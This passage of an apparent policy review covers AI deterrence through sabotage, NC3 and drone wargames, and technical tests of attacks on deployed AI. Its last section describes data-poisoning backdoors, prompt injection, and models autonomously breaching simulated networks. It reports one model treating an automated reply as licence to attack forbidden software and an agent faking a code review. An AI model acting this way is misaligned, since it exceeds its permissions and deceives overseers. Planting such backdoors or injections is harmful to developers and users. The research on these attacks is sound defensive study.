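| Covert sabotage | An insider degrades a training run, so the model turns out weak | None at first |
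| Overt cyberattack | Hackers shut off the cooling and training stops | Their service stops for hours or days |
| Physical attack | A missile destroys the chips | Their service stops until the company finds other machines |
| Broader hostilities | The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI | They face the dangers of war |

Under the proposal, states would try to keep deterrence stable by discussing which projects they would attack, preparing means of sabotage that do limited damage, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals verify what happens inside them. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects too well, because a rival whose hackers can't get in may turn to missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect states to rely on missiles alone if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, and they call such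 a regime dangerously unstable.

### Seeing a bid in time

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could watch each other closely enough for deterrence to work. His article, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Each country can count the other's chips and data centres, but better algorithms also speed up progress and are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than American models. A false alarm or a missed advance would be dangerous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. If China found a better model design and American spies missed it, the United States might do nothing until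 it was too late.

A breakthrough could also come too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They say that in most projections this process takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to interfere.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the plan for inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to admit inspectors, but a state can't credibly threaten to act on a breach that it needs inspectors to detect. Ordinary espionage may be enough to get started, since it can reveal a giant data centre and a company's general plans. It is less likely to reveal how much of the research the AI is doing unaided, which the state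 needs to know to make the threat.

### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast AI development with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. AI improves gradually, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Even recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, has no sharp beginning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think its early stages may already be visible in the crucial role that AI coding agents play in building AI. A state that planned to attack once a rival's AI research became fully automatic would have to decide how much human supervision "fully automatic" allowed.

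Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have other reasons for leaving the grid alone, and a national blackout is a single event that everyone would notice.

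The example also counts against MAIM, because if fear of nuclear retaliation protects the power grid, it may protect data centres too. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American threat, from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage American AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that early, mild sabotage can warn a rival that it has gone too far. Elsewhere in the essay they argue that sabotage deters even if the victim never learns who did it. One attack can't easily do both, because a company that blames a ruined training run on faulty chips receives no warning, and one that suspects sabotage but doesn't know who did it can't tell whose limits it has crossed.

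### Whether a delay is enough

MIRI expects sabotage to slow an AI project without ending it, because developers monitor a model closely during training and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has observed, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly.

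How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month delay would matter little to a ten-year programme, but it would have erased the American lead. The United States would then have a similar reason to set China back six months in return, after which the race would continue with the United States ahead again.

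*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), raises another difficulty, which is that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI project. The state loses the project anyway if it stops, and it might escape sabotage if it carries on. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and answer that a state that carried on would have to spend heavily on defences and would face harsher attacks later, and that its refusal to negotiate would expose its intentions.

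MAIM could deter by denial or by punishment. Denial makes a forbidden act fail, as sabotaging a training run would. Punishment leaves whoever attempts the act worse off even if it succeeds, for example by attacking a country's other assets because it kept training. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial more stable, but doubts that merely delaying a project would deter a government that believed world dominance was at stake. If that doubt is right, MAIM would have to rely on threats of punishment, which are more dangerous.

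### Pressure to move first

Arnold fears a version of Schelling's spiral, in which the United States attacks Chinese projects because it expects China to attack American ones, and China hurries for the same reason. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls that he and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use the system to block the attack, so a would-be saboteur can't safely wait for certainty.

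Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real but say they come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the fear itself, but it doesn't settle whether announcing a policy of sabotage reduces the dangers or adds to them. A rival learns from the announcement what to avoid, but each government also gets a ready-made plan that it could carry out based on bad intelligence.

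In one respect, the pressure to strike first is weaker than in a nuclear crisis, because the victim could still retaliate. If China destroyed an American training cluster, the United States could still use hackers and missiles against Chinese data centres, which would be as exposed as before. China would gain some time but suffer a similar attack in return.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

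Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, such as knowing who attacked and being able to retaliate afterwards, and argue that MAIM meets none of them as securely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these conditions are irrelevant because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They argue that a saboteur tries to prevent an outcome, and so needs neither a weapon that survives an attack nor proof of who is to blame. They instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

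One problem with that comparison is that Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them. Another is that Hendrycks and Khoja describe the American effort as ongoing, which suggests that the threat of sabotage did not deter Iran and that the sabotage had to continue. Mazarr objects that peace between the nuclear powers rested on secure second-strike capabilities, while MAIM requires both sides to stand ready to strike first.

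A formal model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), shows what difference retaliation makes. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the prize if it does, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of striking. Striking and waiting are equally attractive when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0. The prize therefore has to be larger than

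V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 122 when π, the chance of success, is 90%, or 9,100 when π is 10%. Well-protected arsenals keep π low, so almost no prize is worth a first strike.

The model contrasts this with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It assumes that the first state to build AGI that obeys it will dominate everyone else completely, leaving the loser no means of retaliating. If the winner's AGI doesn't obey it, both sides suffer the full disaster. Under these assumptions, nothing makes it safe for a state to wait. MAIM would in effect supply the missing threat before the race ends, by making any attempt to win likely to fail. But the model's bleak result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything.

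### Preventive war and lasting advantage

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, even if it sees no sign of an attack now. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two reasons AGI might tempt a state to go to war: to secure AGI's advantages for itself, or to deny them to a rival. The second is closer to MAIM. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage.

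Promises do little to calm this fear. Delaney observes that the United States could promise never to overthrow China's government, but nobody could enforce that promise once the United States was dominant. He suggests that the United States might train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that safeguard, but he doubts that American leaders would accept such tight limits on themselves.

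In the invented example, peace was worth 50 to each state and an even war 30. Suppose that living under a dominant rival is worth 5, and that a war now would certainly prevent it. A state that puts the chance of being dominated at p expects 50 − 45p if it waits, so war is the better choice when p is above about 0.44. If the prospect of nuclear retaliation lowers the value of war from 30 to −450, the state will accept domination instead. It would attack only if it expected something far worse from the rival's AI. If that outcome is worth −1,000, war is the better choice when p is above about 0.48. The decision therefore depends as much on how bad leaders think defeat would be as on how likely they think it is.

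Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect restraint. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk again, especially if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also expect an AI race to make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

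Much depends on whether anyone can gain a lasting advantage. The political scientist James Fearon discusses this in an essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to track down a rival's submarines and mobile missiles or to build a perfect missile shield, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. Delaney adds that an attack on a nuclear arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads intact.

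A lead could also disappear quickly. An article in Lawfare argues that AI capabilities will spread faster than past weapons did because rivals can copy or reverse-engineer them fairly easily. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to help some fields years before others, so no single moment would give one side total control. The case for MAIM depends instead on a recursion turning a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. Nobody has yet observed a full recursion, so past experience can't show which expectation is right.

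Leaders act on what they believe, so even an unfounded fear could start a war. Mazarr sees no sign that either government currently expects a sudden defeat. To lower the risk, he would make AI infrastructure more resilient, as would Frelinger and Mueller in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Mazarr's version includes hiding and dispersing it so that nobody could hope to cripple it. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave projects exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a heavily protected project as evidence of a bid for dominance.

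### When the AI is already in use

MAIM applies less easily to deployed systems because most of them don't threaten a rival's survival. A model that schedules hospital appointments, for example, gives nobody a reason to risk war. The main exception is the fleet of AI researchers that Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as a red line. The argument from fear applies fully to this fleet, which counts as deployed because it is doing work, even if its owner never offers it to customers.

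Rivals can usually see a deployed system more easily than one in training. A foreign government can open an account with a commercial model and test it, but it would need spies to learn about an unfinished one. It could not tell from the account whether an army uses a modified copy to plan its supplies. Seeing a system once it is deployed also leaves little time to respond. MIRI warns that the latest anyone could possibly react is when a model capable of recursion is already in use.

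Sabotage becomes harder in some ways once a model is trained. Training a leading model ties up a very large cluster for a long time, but the finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy to many sites, so bombing one site may only slow the service down. Mazarr already doubts that either power could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and dispersed copies would add more targets.

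Dispersing copies of a model does not protect against a backdoor that they all share, and even a false claim to have planted one might work. Delaney suggests that China could hold back an American project by planting hidden flaws in American models, or merely saying that it had, so that the United States would be afraid to use them for sensitive work. The same claim could cause immediate trouble for an army that already relies on such a model, because its commanders would have to choose between trusting the model and fighting without it.

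The harm to bystanders is also much greater. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services, so that they don't attack data centres that only serve consumers. Arnold is not optimistic that governments would do this accurately and in time. Building data centres in remote places keeps people away from an explosion, but it doesn't protect a distant hospital that depends on the machines. Delaney notes that because AI is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, the victim may see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended. If one strike stops both hospitals and army logistics, the victim's government will find it hard to believe that the attacker only wanted to slow AI research.

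This makes the threat more frightening, but not necessarily better at deterring a bid for dominance. The threat can also be used for other purposes. Under MAIM, a state can remove the reason for sabotage by stopping its project. But suppose A can shut down the AI that runs B's ports, and demands that B give up a disputed island. If B gives in, A can still shut down the ports and may make another demand. MIRI considers a related case, in which a state threatens harmless AI systems, or assets unrelated to AI, to force a rival to admit inspectors. It expects governments to resist this as blackmail.

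The pressure to move first also returns when armed forces rely on the AI under attack, because the attacker can hope to avoid retaliation until the victim's cyber units and missile crews switch to their fallbacks.

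## Wargames and experiments on vulnerable command systems

In theory, a government that fears losing its command systems has reasons both to strike early and to hold back. No nuclear crisis has yet tested this, so researchers use wargames, in which people play leaders in an invented crisis. The largest relevant game concerns nuclear command systems (NC3), not AI. Its players did not behave as most writing on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons predicts.

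### The 580-player game

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of "Our State", with members taking posts such as head of state and defence minister. The rival, "Other State", has equal forces, including nuclear weapons. In the milder of two crises, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State, claims the region and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear ones. In the severe crisis, it invades Our State and mobilises its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering a pre-emptive nuclear strike. For each crisis, the team wrote a response plan, choosing from sixteen possible actions, and each player then answered a survey.

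The teams' briefings differed only in two sheets of intelligence. One stated whether the team had a cyber exploit, here a way into Other State's NC3 that could stop it from launching nuclear weapons. The other stated whether Other State had the same kind of access to the team's own NC3. Both sheets described the attack in nearly identical language, as highly likely to succeed, effective for an unknown length of time and hard to trace at first. Schneider and her co-authors randomly assigned teams to the four possible combinations. All 115 teams played the milder crisis, and 97 also played the severe one.

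| Condition | Teams | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Used exploit, milder crisis | Used exploit, severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 30 | 38% | About 23% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 27 | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 29 | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 29 | 28% | – | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the severe one, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert and 9% used them.

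Teams with only a vulnerability never used nuclear weapons. They were no more likely than the control teams to go on alert in the milder crisis, and were the least likely of all the groups to do so in the severe one. These results don't fit the idea that fear of losing control drives leaders to strike first, which would have made these teams the most dangerous. Every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. About half the teams in the severe crisis had one, so if exploits made no difference, the chance that every team using nuclear weapons would have had one is well under 1%.

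The other gaps in the table are less reliable. In the milder crisis, about 22 of the 57 teams with exploits went on alert, compared with 16 of the 58 without, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The difference between 21% and 11% for nuclear use amounts to about two teams.

### Why vulnerable teams held back

Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, about 60% believed it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons in the milder crisis, and 48% believed so in the severe one. Some explained that they doubted their weapons would work. This differs from the usual "use it or lose it" fear, in which leaders expect their weapons to work now but perhaps not later. A leader who suspects that a rival already has access to the launch system has less reason to expect an early launch to succeed.

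Reluctance to be the first to use nuclear weapons also played a large part. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of state for pushing to use them. The control teams never used nuclear weapons either, so the game could not have shown that vulnerability reduces nuclear use. The evidence for restraint comes mostly from what players wrote about their reasons. None of the vulnerability-only teams in the severe crisis used nuclear weapons, but there were only about two dozen of them, so the true rate of use could still be up to one in eight.

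Some vulnerable teams protected their ability to retaliate in other ways, by giving launch authority to junior commanders or planning to automate the launch. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to inform Other State of the order. That might deter a cyberattack, but it would also make a successful one a trigger for nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues rank delegation and automation among the main dangers they found. They support this with quotations from the plans rather than rates for each condition, so it is hard to judge how common these responses were.

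### The attraction of an exploit

Most teams with an exploit used it once the crisis became severe. Many players thought this was less escalatory than an air strike because it was covert and Other State might not trace it. The most common reason they gave for using it was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack.

The exploit also seemed to encourage other attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. In the severe crisis, 43 teams planned to attack those forces. Twenty planned to use the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other means such as aircraft or special forces, and only four relied on other means alone. One team intended to disable Other State's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

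Schneider and her co-authors attribute this behaviour to overconfidence. This is plausible, but the teams had been told that the exploit would probably work, and a team that uses a weapon its intelligence service recommends isn't obviously overconfident. Better evidence of overconfidence is that just over 30% of the teams without the exploit planned to attack Other State's NC3 in the severe crisis, although they had been told they had no access to it. Players also tended to assume they could repair their own vulnerability, despite being told that nobody knew how.

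Teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability come closest to the earlier invented example of two states that can each disable the other. In the milder crisis, they used the exploit about half as often as teams with only an exploit. In the severe crisis, they used it slightly more often, and several said they were worried about their own NC3. Fear therefore led some teams to strike first, but with a cyberattack instead of a nuclear weapon. One wrote that it had to assume its system was compromised and would attack Other State's system to buy time.

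The invented example predicts this pattern, because an enemy that has invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces looks much more likely to attack. But with 30 or fewer teams in each condition, either difference could be due to chance.

### Players, sites and rules

About 71% of the players were American and 73% were men. More than half described themselves as senior professionals, 16% had nuclear expertise and 15% had cyber expertise. The players included naval officers in Norway and Argentina, weapons specialists at Sandia National Laboratories, graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and at least one former head of state, who played online. Teams with a nuclear expert were not obviously more cautious. Six of these 48 teams used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis, a slightly higher rate than average.

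Where the game was played mattered at least as much as the intelligence sheets. In the milder crisis, seven of the 12 teams in Argentina put their nuclear forces on alert. None of the seven teams at Tufts University did, although five of them had an exploit. Random assignment balances such differences across conditions only on average, and with so few teams at each site the balance was rough. The game is therefore better evidence that exploits tempt people than of how often a real cabinet would act on that temptation.

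Each team planned without a live opponent, and the severe crisis began the same way whatever the team had done before. This made the 115 plans comparable, but it removed the spiral of fear that Schelling described. The two states were also equally strong, whereas Gartzke and Lindsay expect the greatest danger between a strong state and a weak one. When asked in the survey how a stronger or weaker opponent would have changed their plans, at least 40% of players said they would have used more cyber operations in either case.

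Schneider and colleagues made the exploit more powerful than most real ones would be, reasoning that if even such an exploit had no effect, weaker ones probably wouldn't either. The exploit did have an effect, so the game can't show whether leaders would be as bold with one that might fail.

### From nuclear command to AI

The exploit in the game is a covert disabling capability. No team could take over Other State's missiles, so the game provides no evidence about takeover. No team lost its own NC3. The players knew only that they might lose it, so we can infer little from their calm about how a government would react in the first hour of a real outage, when it must decide whether an attack is about to follow.

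The lack of pre-emptive nuclear use is the finding least likely to carry over to AI. Players had strong moral and practical reasons not to fire a nuclear weapon first, and most of those reasons don't apply to conventional drones. Suppose an army learns that its enemy can disable the AI model directing the army's drones. The army could launch them that night without breaking the nuclear taboo, and in the severe crisis 85% of the teams launched air attacks anyway.

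Doubt about whether its AI still works may restrain an army that fears a hidden intrusion, much as it restrained the vulnerable teams. Such doubt would do less to restrain an army that depends on a foreign supplier. If the supplier's government announces that service will end on Friday, the army can be fairly sure that its AI will work on Thursday. No condition in the game resembled this true case of "use it or lose it".

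The temptation to use an exploit seems more likely to carry over to AI systems. Cabinets that were willing to attack a nuclear launch system because a cyberattack seemed mild would presumably hesitate less to attack a model that plans supply convoys. Jacquelyn Schneider, the game's lead author, draws a similar lesson in an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*. She had expected uncertainty to be the main cause of war, but her games persuaded her that confidence is more dangerous.

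She also suspects that AI will give users misplaced certainty, because developers designed current assistants to make people feel confident in the answers. An officer who trusts such an assistant would be easier to deceive with corrupted data. This is a hypothesis for her next paper, not a result of the game.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Drones make it easier to study how leaders respond to an actual loss. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked seven teams of people with military experience (28 in total) to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down a reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an uncrewed Predator, and the other three learned that it was a similar plane whose crew of four had all been killed. The scenario was otherwise identical, and each team had 30 minutes.

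All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, random assignment would produce this split only once in 35 times. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Some joked about the loss, and one concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Among the teams that lost a crew, an army colonel announced that "the gloves are off", and two teams planned to send forces across the border to recover the bodies.

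Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers on a similar scenario, asking them to choose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited air strike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This held even when the crewed aircraft's pilot was rescued, so the difference doesn't depend entirely on deaths.

Switching off an AI model also kills nobody directly, so a government might respond with protests or sanctions. But the officers regarded a Predator as nearly disposable, and an army can't treat its only planning model that way. Lin-Greenberg expects stronger retaliation if repeated losses seriously weaken a state's ability to operate. The drones were also unarmed. If an intruder took over an armed drone and killed its owner's soldiers with it, the experiment would give no reason to expect restraint, because the owner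 would be responding to deaths.

A mild response can also encourage more attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders who expect little retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. He explains in the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that states are also more willing to send drones into disputes. AI systems could likewise face many small disabling attacks, each seemingly too minor to fight over. Whether this is safer than a few large attacks depends on whether an attacker can tell which systems its rival considers expendable.

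### Retaliation for cyberattacks

The public also seems to treat a cyberattack as less serious than a physical attack that does the same damage. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) cites a 2019 survey study by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider that found less support for retaliation when the attack came through a network. The paper also notes that people's psychological responses to cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism are similar, so the reason isn't clear, but it can't simply be that cyberattacks don't frighten people.

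*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), an article on the political-science blog The Monkey Cage, describes cyber crisis games and a related survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52% of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred to escalate with offensive action. Survey respondents are in a very different position from a cabinet that has just lost its air-defence software, but players who took the part of leaders in Beijing in the games also preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby.

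This tolerance has limits. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das varied the effects of a cyberattack and how certain it was who had carried it out. Support for retaliatory air strikes was much higher when the attack killed Americans than when it caused economic harm. For AI, the equivalent distinction is between shutting down a model that processes tax returns and shutting down one that runs a hospital's emergency department.

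In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked cadets at the US Military Academy how they would respond to attacks that the aggressor could deny because it used cyber operations or a proxy group. The cadets were more likely to favour escalation after these attacks than after attacks the aggressor couldn't deny, but they chose less intense forms of it. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks are so cheap that a proportionate response won't discourage the next one, which pushes the victim to escalate.

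That result seems inconsistent with the finding that cyberattacks attract less support for retaliation. The cadets may differ from the public, and asking people whether they want any escalation can produce a different answer from asking how much force they would support. Neither group faces the consequences of its choice. If future officers would respond as the cadets did, an attacker that secretly corrupts an army's AI should expect some retaliation even if it denies involvement, though probably not a bombing campaign.

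The research on proxies may also apply to suppliers. Sukin and Hedgecock cite a study by Scott Williamson in which people wanted forceful retaliation against a proxy as much as against the state behind it, but blamed that state less when it acted through a proxy. A company plays a similar role when it cuts off a foreign army's AI systems at the request of its home government. The government might escape some of the blame, and the company's offices and data centres abroad might become targets. However, a supplier is easier to connect to its government than a militia is to the state behind it, especially if the government has issued a public order.

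### Exercises in sabotaging AI

The tabletop exercises that Abecassis observed are closer to the subject, because the players could attack a rival's AI. Like the teams in the NC3 game, they were willing to use covert means when they had them. But they attacked AI that was still in development, which leaves the victim's existing forces intact. Abecassis also described what he saw rather than comparing teams that had the means of sabotage with similar teams that did not.

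A variation on the 580-player game could test deployed AI more directly. The organisers could tell some teams that a foreign supplier can switch off the model their army uses, tell others that an intruder may be able to take it over, and give a control group a model that nobody else can reach. Halfway through, the model would fail for some teams without explanation, and they would have to decide whether the cause was a fault, a commercial dispute or the start of a war. Teams would face a live opponent, so each side's fear could increase the other's, which the NC3 game did not allow.

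The organisers could also give half the teams in each condition a fallback their crews had practised. If the earlier theory is right, those teams should be more willing to wait when the screens go blank, and their opponents should be less eager to attack the model.

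## Technical tests of attacks on deployed AI

Schneider and colleagues told the players in their wargame that the exploit was highly likely to succeed. A real attack on an AI system might be less likely to work, and a state has less reason to strike first with an unreliable capability. It also matters whether the attacker can choose its victims, how long the effect lasts, whether the victim notices, and how soon it can repair the damage. Researchers have tested some of these factors on language models and simulated company networks, which are very different from weapons and military networks. Many of the newest results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

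### Poisoned training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, where attackers can also publish. Poisoning means planting documents that change what a model learns, usually to create a backdoor that does nothing until a chosen phrase, the trigger, appears in the model's input. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison.

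Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal prose without it, although the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

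This backdoor disables a model on command. Two other experiments came closer to takeover. In one, a model switched from English to German after the trigger but not after similar phrases. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to refuse harmful requests unless they included the trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Anyone who knows the trigger can make such a model comply with requests its owner wanted it to refuse. However, none of the experiments made an AI agent carry out a hostile action.

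It is less certain how long a backdoor would last. When Souly and colleagues kept training the German-switching models on clean text, the trigger slowly lost its effect, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Developers also train new models at length to be helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this training, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive.

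The victim would probably notice nothing until the trigger appeared, because the fine-tuned models scored about as well on standard tests with the backdoor as without it. But the developer has the advantage of moving second, since the attacker must choose its documents in advance, while the developer can filter the data before training and search the finished model for hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues call for more research on both defences, especially against attacks that use so few documents.

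Souly's team knew that the poison was in the training data, but a foreign intelligence service that scattered documents across the web couldn't be sure that a developer would collect them, that they would get through its filters, or that an army would use the resulting model. The service would also need a way to get the trigger into the model's input during a war. A drone's vehicle-recognition model learns from images, and an army may train it on its own footage, which an outsider could poison only through an intrusion or an insider. The laboratory result applies more directly to an army that adapts a public language model for its staff officers.

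An attacker who plants a backdoor through web pages can choose when to trigger it, but not which developers' models acquire it. Every developer that trains on the same pages may end up with the same backdoor, including developers in the attacker's own country. The attacker can protect those developers by keeping the trigger secret, but a third party that discovers the trigger could use it against any of the affected developers.

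### Deceiving an agent through what it reads

An AI agent is a model that can act, for example by sending messages or running programs. It reads web pages, emails and files as it works. An attacker who can write to any of these can hide instructions in them, a method known as prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the training data or to the computers that host the model. The effect of the attack depends on the agent's permissions. An attacker can corrupt a summary if the agent only summarises intelligence reports, and may be able to reroute fuel convoys if the agent can also do that.

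An AISI test gives some indirect evidence of how easily an agent can mistake a message for an order. AISI put GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in a simulation where some software was off limits. The model often asked for permission before attacking that software, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The test did not measure how often hijacking through hidden instructions succeeds. Still, if an agent accepts a stock reply as permission to attack, its owner should not count on it to reject a forged order.

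Agents can also try this method on others. The programmer Simon Willison describes a case from AISI's testing in which an agent submitted code containing hidden instructions to a real project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it.

For military AI, the equivalent of a doctored web page is often a doctored sensor reading. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists the four attacks on military AI that experts considered most likely. Two target the AI's inputs: blinding the sensors on reconnaissance platforms, and spreading misinformation that the algorithms cannot fit to any pattern. The other two are cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. The list is expert opinion and includes no success rates.

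Jamming and false signals can have reversible effects, but Kunertova points out that they require enough power and range, and detailed knowledge of the enemy's signals. Jamming also does little to a drone that flies without a communications link. Operators will usually know that something is wrong when a sensor is blinded, but they may not notice when they receive a plausible false picture. The CSET research described earlier suggests that retraining a model against one kind of deception can leave it open to others.

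### Breaking into the network

Taking control of the computers that host a model is the most flexible of the three methods, because the intruder can then delete the model, alter its answers or give it new instructions. AISI uses simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether AI models can carry out such intrusions unaided. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

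Those networks were easy targets because, as AISI acknowledged, they lacked active defenders and defensive software, and its experts had built in the chain of weaknesses that the models had to find. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with no built-in attack route. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for corporate, management and research computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors for malicious activity. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

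AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research computers. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

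Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate of around 80%, and several conditions made the task easier than a real attack might be. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. AISI also chose to switch off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main password protections, and to run the range with nobody watching the network or responding to alarms. However, AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results.

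The lack of a security team in the test matters most for stability, because it means the test can't show whether a victim would notice the attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A run of 15 hours would give such a team some time to act. Haigh also warns that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

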